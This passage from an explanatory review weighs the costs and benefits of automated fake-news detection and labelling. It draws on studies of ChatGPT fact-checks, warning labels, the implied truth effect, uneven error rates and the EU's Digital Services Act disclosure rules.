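| Removes it | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that losing a believer in a true story is as bad as gaining one for a fake story. Labelling then does more good than harm only if more than 51 percent of the flagged stories are fake. For removal or a lower ranking, the threshold is 61 percent. The 70 percent detector meets both thresholds when half of all stories are fake. When 1 percent are fake, only 2.3 percent of the stories it flags are fake, and the only defensible use of its flags is to put stories in the review queue.

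When fakes are rare, labelling stories "real" as well as "fake" can make readers more accurate even if the detector is bad at finding fakes. If readers responded as they did in the experiment, warnings alone would lower their accuracy by about 7 points in a feed with 1 percent fakes. Warnings and "real" labels together would raise it by about 3 points. But a program that labelled every story real would raise it by about 14 points, because these readers doubted 42 percent of true stories and nearly all the stories in the feed are true.

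### Verdicts from a language model

A language model's verdict can come with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, but it doesn't necessarily help readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-check, some saw one from ChatGPT, some could click to reveal ChatGPT's, and some saw one written by a person.

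ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure.

The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by an estimated 4.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 10.0-point fall to a 0.9-point rise. The fall could be due to chance, but the interval suggests that any benefit would be small, even though ChatGPT had identified 90 percent of the false headlines.

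Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. Perhaps readers took "unsure" to mean that the story might well be true. Two headlines are too few to establish a general rule, but the result gives designers reason to doubt that abstaining is harmless. ChatGPT's correct verdicts did some good, since participants became 11.1 points more willing to share the true headlines it had called true.

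The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. The comparison with ChatGPT was unfair, because each human fact-check began with a clear and correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, while ChatGPT was vague about most true headlines. The researchers also tested the human fact-checks a year later than the others. Newer models with search may do better. In the Grok study, the bots' fact-checks improved beliefs about as much as professional ones usually do.

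Letting readers decide when to consult the model may not solve the problem. Among participants who could choose, belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false was 29 points higher when they had opened the fact-check than when they hadn't. They may have opened it for headlines they already believed and then disregarded the answer, so the difference doesn't show that the fact-check persuaded them the headlines were true.

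Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, in which professional fact-checkers' warnings appeared on most of the false posts. The warnings cut belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and sharing by 24.7 percent. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, they still cut belief by 12.9 percent. This is good evidence that accurate labels work, but a detector with 70 percent specificity would also put warnings on 30 percent of true stories.

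Labels also have to be visible and credible to the people who need them. In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer (2025) reports that tags identifying state-run outlets did not change belief in those outlets' false claims, apparently because few people noticed the tags. Fact-check labels on the same kind of material did reduce belief. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, Blanchar and Norris (2024) tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. The tags had little effect overall but increased belief among some politically knowledgeable Trump voters.

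### Do readers trust a machine's verdict?

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts that had been flagged as false, supposedly by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some posts came with an explanation that cited contradicting evidence or pointed to suspicious wording, and others had no explanation. Participants trusted the two sources about equally, according to Penn State University's account of the research (McVerry, 2026, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*).

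Two opposite views of machines seem to have cancelled out in their effect on trust. Liao and colleagues explain that participants trusted the system more when it made them think of machines as objective and precise, and less when it made them think that machines lack human judgment. Participants preferred either kind of explanation to none, but they understood explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording. This is a disadvantage for detectors that judge style, because their explanations can only be based on wording.

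With about 145 people per source, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in trust. Equal trust also isn't necessarily desirable, because readers who trust a 70 percent detector as much as a careful fact-checker trust the detector too much or the fact-checker too little. Liao hopes that explanations will help people calibrate their trust, but testing this would require showing them both right and wrong verdicts.

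Other experiments give mixed results. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), participants saw eight posts. Four were false and carried warnings from other users, the platform, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI warnings worked slightly better than the rest. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism?* (2026) reports that crediting a fact-check to AI made it no more effective in a test on 526 people. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the United States and Britain in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted similarly to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation.

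Whether a verdict is right therefore seems to matter much more than its source. In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, accuracy was 36 points higher with correct verdicts than with wrong ones.

### Stories without a label

Warnings can also change what readers think of stories that don't carry one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, suspected that people would assume someone had checked a story without a warning and found it true. They showed 5,271 Mechanical Turk workers 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

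The tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But perceived accuracy rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These effects are tiny, perhaps because the tag was easy to overlook.

In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing and told them that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and the third saw those stamps as well as "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

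| Share of headlines that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, 38 percent of participants said they thought the unstamped ones had passed a check. When stamps marked both true and false headlines, 16 percent said so.

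For a detector, the unstamped false headlines are its misses. A miss is therefore worse than having no detector, because readers become more willing to share the fake than they would have been. If r is the detector's recall, the average willingness to share a false headline with "FALSE" stamps only is:

r × 16.1 + (1 − r) × 36.2

Average willingness to share false headlines falls below the original 29.8 percent if recall is above about 32 percent. Pennycook and colleagues likewise estimate that warnings do net harm if they reach fewer than a third of false headlines. With 70 percent recall, the average is 22.1 percent, so on this measure even a mediocre detector would help, though a very cautious one might not. Setting the 70 percent detector's threshold strictly enough to flag only 0.5 percent of true stories would reduce its recall to about 6 percent, and average willingness to share would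 rise to 35 percent. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because people who rarely see a warning have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence.

Readers can be rational to trust a story more when the detector doesn't flag it. If half of all stories are fake, a story that the 70 percent detector doesn't flag has a 70 percent chance of being true, up from 50 percent. But if only 1 percent are fake, the chance rises from 99 to 99.6 percent, so a well-informed reader would barely change their mind. In an ordinary feed, where fake stories are rare, the danger comes mostly from readers who overestimate how much the detector catches.

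"TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect in the experiment, but all those stamps were correct. If a detector labelled every story, it would label every fake it missed as true. When Tafur and Sarkar tested this, people recognised 51 percent of the fakes instead of 63 percent. "TRUE" stamps on some headlines also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp.

The implied truth effect does not always appear. In an experiment where ordinary users posted short corrections, the uncorrected posts gained no credibility. The corrections had little effect even on the posts they were attached to, and few readers would assume that other users had checked everything else. The effect may be limited to systems that seem to check most of what people see.

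### Who bears the errors

Overall accuracy doesn't show whose stories a detector gets wrong. Aïmeur and colleagues argue that false alarms can suppress minority or dissenting views. They also warn that a detector may catch many political fakes while missing rare medical ones, which could do more harm. If 900 of 1,000 fakes are political and 100 are medical, a detector that catches 75 percent of the political fakes but only 25 percent of the medical ones has 70 percent recall overall (675 + 25 = 700).

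False alarms can be just as uneven. If a detector wrongly flags 4 percent of 900 true stories from large Western outlets and 14 percent of 100 from non-Western outlets, its overall false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Even at equal rates, false alarms could hurt a small newspaper more than a large one, because the large one has its own website and subscribers, while the small one may depend on the platform for most of its readers.

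Aïmeur and colleagues argue plausibly that such disparities could arise, but the detector in their example of non-Western bias is hypothetical. They also note that research on reducing bias has focused on politics and given too little attention to race and socioeconomic status.

Researchers have measured performance gaps between languages in the *CommunityFact* test and between news organisations' and ordinary users' posts in Belanger's. But a combined score can't show whether the lower-scoring group has more false alarms, more misses or both.

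To detect a gap in false-alarm rates as large as 4 versus 14 percent with 80 percent power, a developer would need only about 125 true stories from each group of outlets. A smaller gap would take many more. The difficult part is deciding which groups to compare and making sure that their stories cover similar subjects.

People can also cause uneven errors deliberately. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites Hameleers and Marquart's finding that maliciously applied misinformation labels can make authentic content less credible. Someone who learned what triggers a detector could try to get an opponent's true stories flagged.

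Aïmeur and colleagues want detectors to give explanations that the public can examine, and think platforms should tell readers when a verdict they saw turns out to be wrong. Correcting the label alone does little for readers who have already dismissed the story and won't see it again.

### What platforms have to disclose in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break these figures down by official EU language. When a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking the rules, it must give the user its reasons and let them complain. These duties make wrongful removals easier to discover, but a published error rate is hard to interpret unless the platform explains how it found the errors.

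Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 100 of the users affected appeal and win. If the platform counts only successful appeals as errors, it will report an error rate of 1 percent. If people rechecked a random sample of the removals, they would find that about 10 percent were wrong. Appeals also depend on whether users understand the process and think it worth their time, so a low number of successful appeals in one language may mean either that the detector is accurate in that language or that users are discouraged from appealing.

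A single error rate for all moderation can hide poor performance on news. If a platform removes 990,000 posts as spam and is wrong about 1 percent of them, and removes 10,000 news posts as false and is wrong about 40 percent, its combined error rate is 1.4 percent. That rate mostly reflects spam, which accounts for 99 percent of the removals and is usually much easier to recognise than a false claim.

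An error rate for removals doesn't count the fakes a platform misses either. If a platform removed only ten posts a year, all of them fake, and left a million fakes online, its removal error rate would be zero.

The disclosures can still be useful. If a platform uses the same method every year, a sudden rise in its error rate deserves an explanation, and so does a large difference in error rates between two languages. To compare the system properly with people, the platform would need to publish false alarms and misses separately for news, along with its human moderators' error rates on the same posts.

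### The cost of doing nothing

Platforms shouldn't require a detector to be perfect before using it. Switching it off prevents its false alarms, but fakes then stay online until a person finds them, and people make mistakes too.

Human labeling is also slow. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email saying that Facebook took more than three days to apply its "disputed" tag after fact-checkers had rejected a story. If a story gets 80 percent of its views in that time, a correct label reaches only the remaining 20 percent. A detector can judge a story within seconds, so using it to order the fact-checkers' queue could shorten the delay.

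Human fact-checking has measurable benefits outside the laboratory. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* compared stories that journalists checked between December 2021 and June 2023 with similar ones they considered but did not check. Fact-checks reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8 percent, and the whole effect came from stories rated "False". Users also deleted more than twice as many posts about the checked stories, and those whose posts had featured in such stories became less likely to share misinformation later. These results support acting on reliable verdicts, but they also suggest how a detector's false alarms could do lasting damage, since users might delete true posts and become reluctant to share similar ones.

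Some measures against misinformation don't require a verdict on individual stories. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes advertisements that encouraged people to think about accuracy before sharing. In a test on 33 million Facebook users, the advertisements reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6 percent among people who had shared it before. The researchers measured this for only an hour after each advertisement appeared. The effect is small, but the method is cheap and cannot mislabel a story.

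Martel, who co-wrote the synthesis on warning labels, told Glauser that AI, professional fact-checkers and community notes have great promise when platforms use them together. AI could handle myths that others have already debunked and refer breaking news to people. That arrangement depends on people continuing to check claims. Glauser reports that submissions of Community Notes on X fell substantially around the time the Grok bot launched in March 2025. The fall could have other causes, but if users check fewer posts because a bot is available, fewer people will catch the bot's mistakes.
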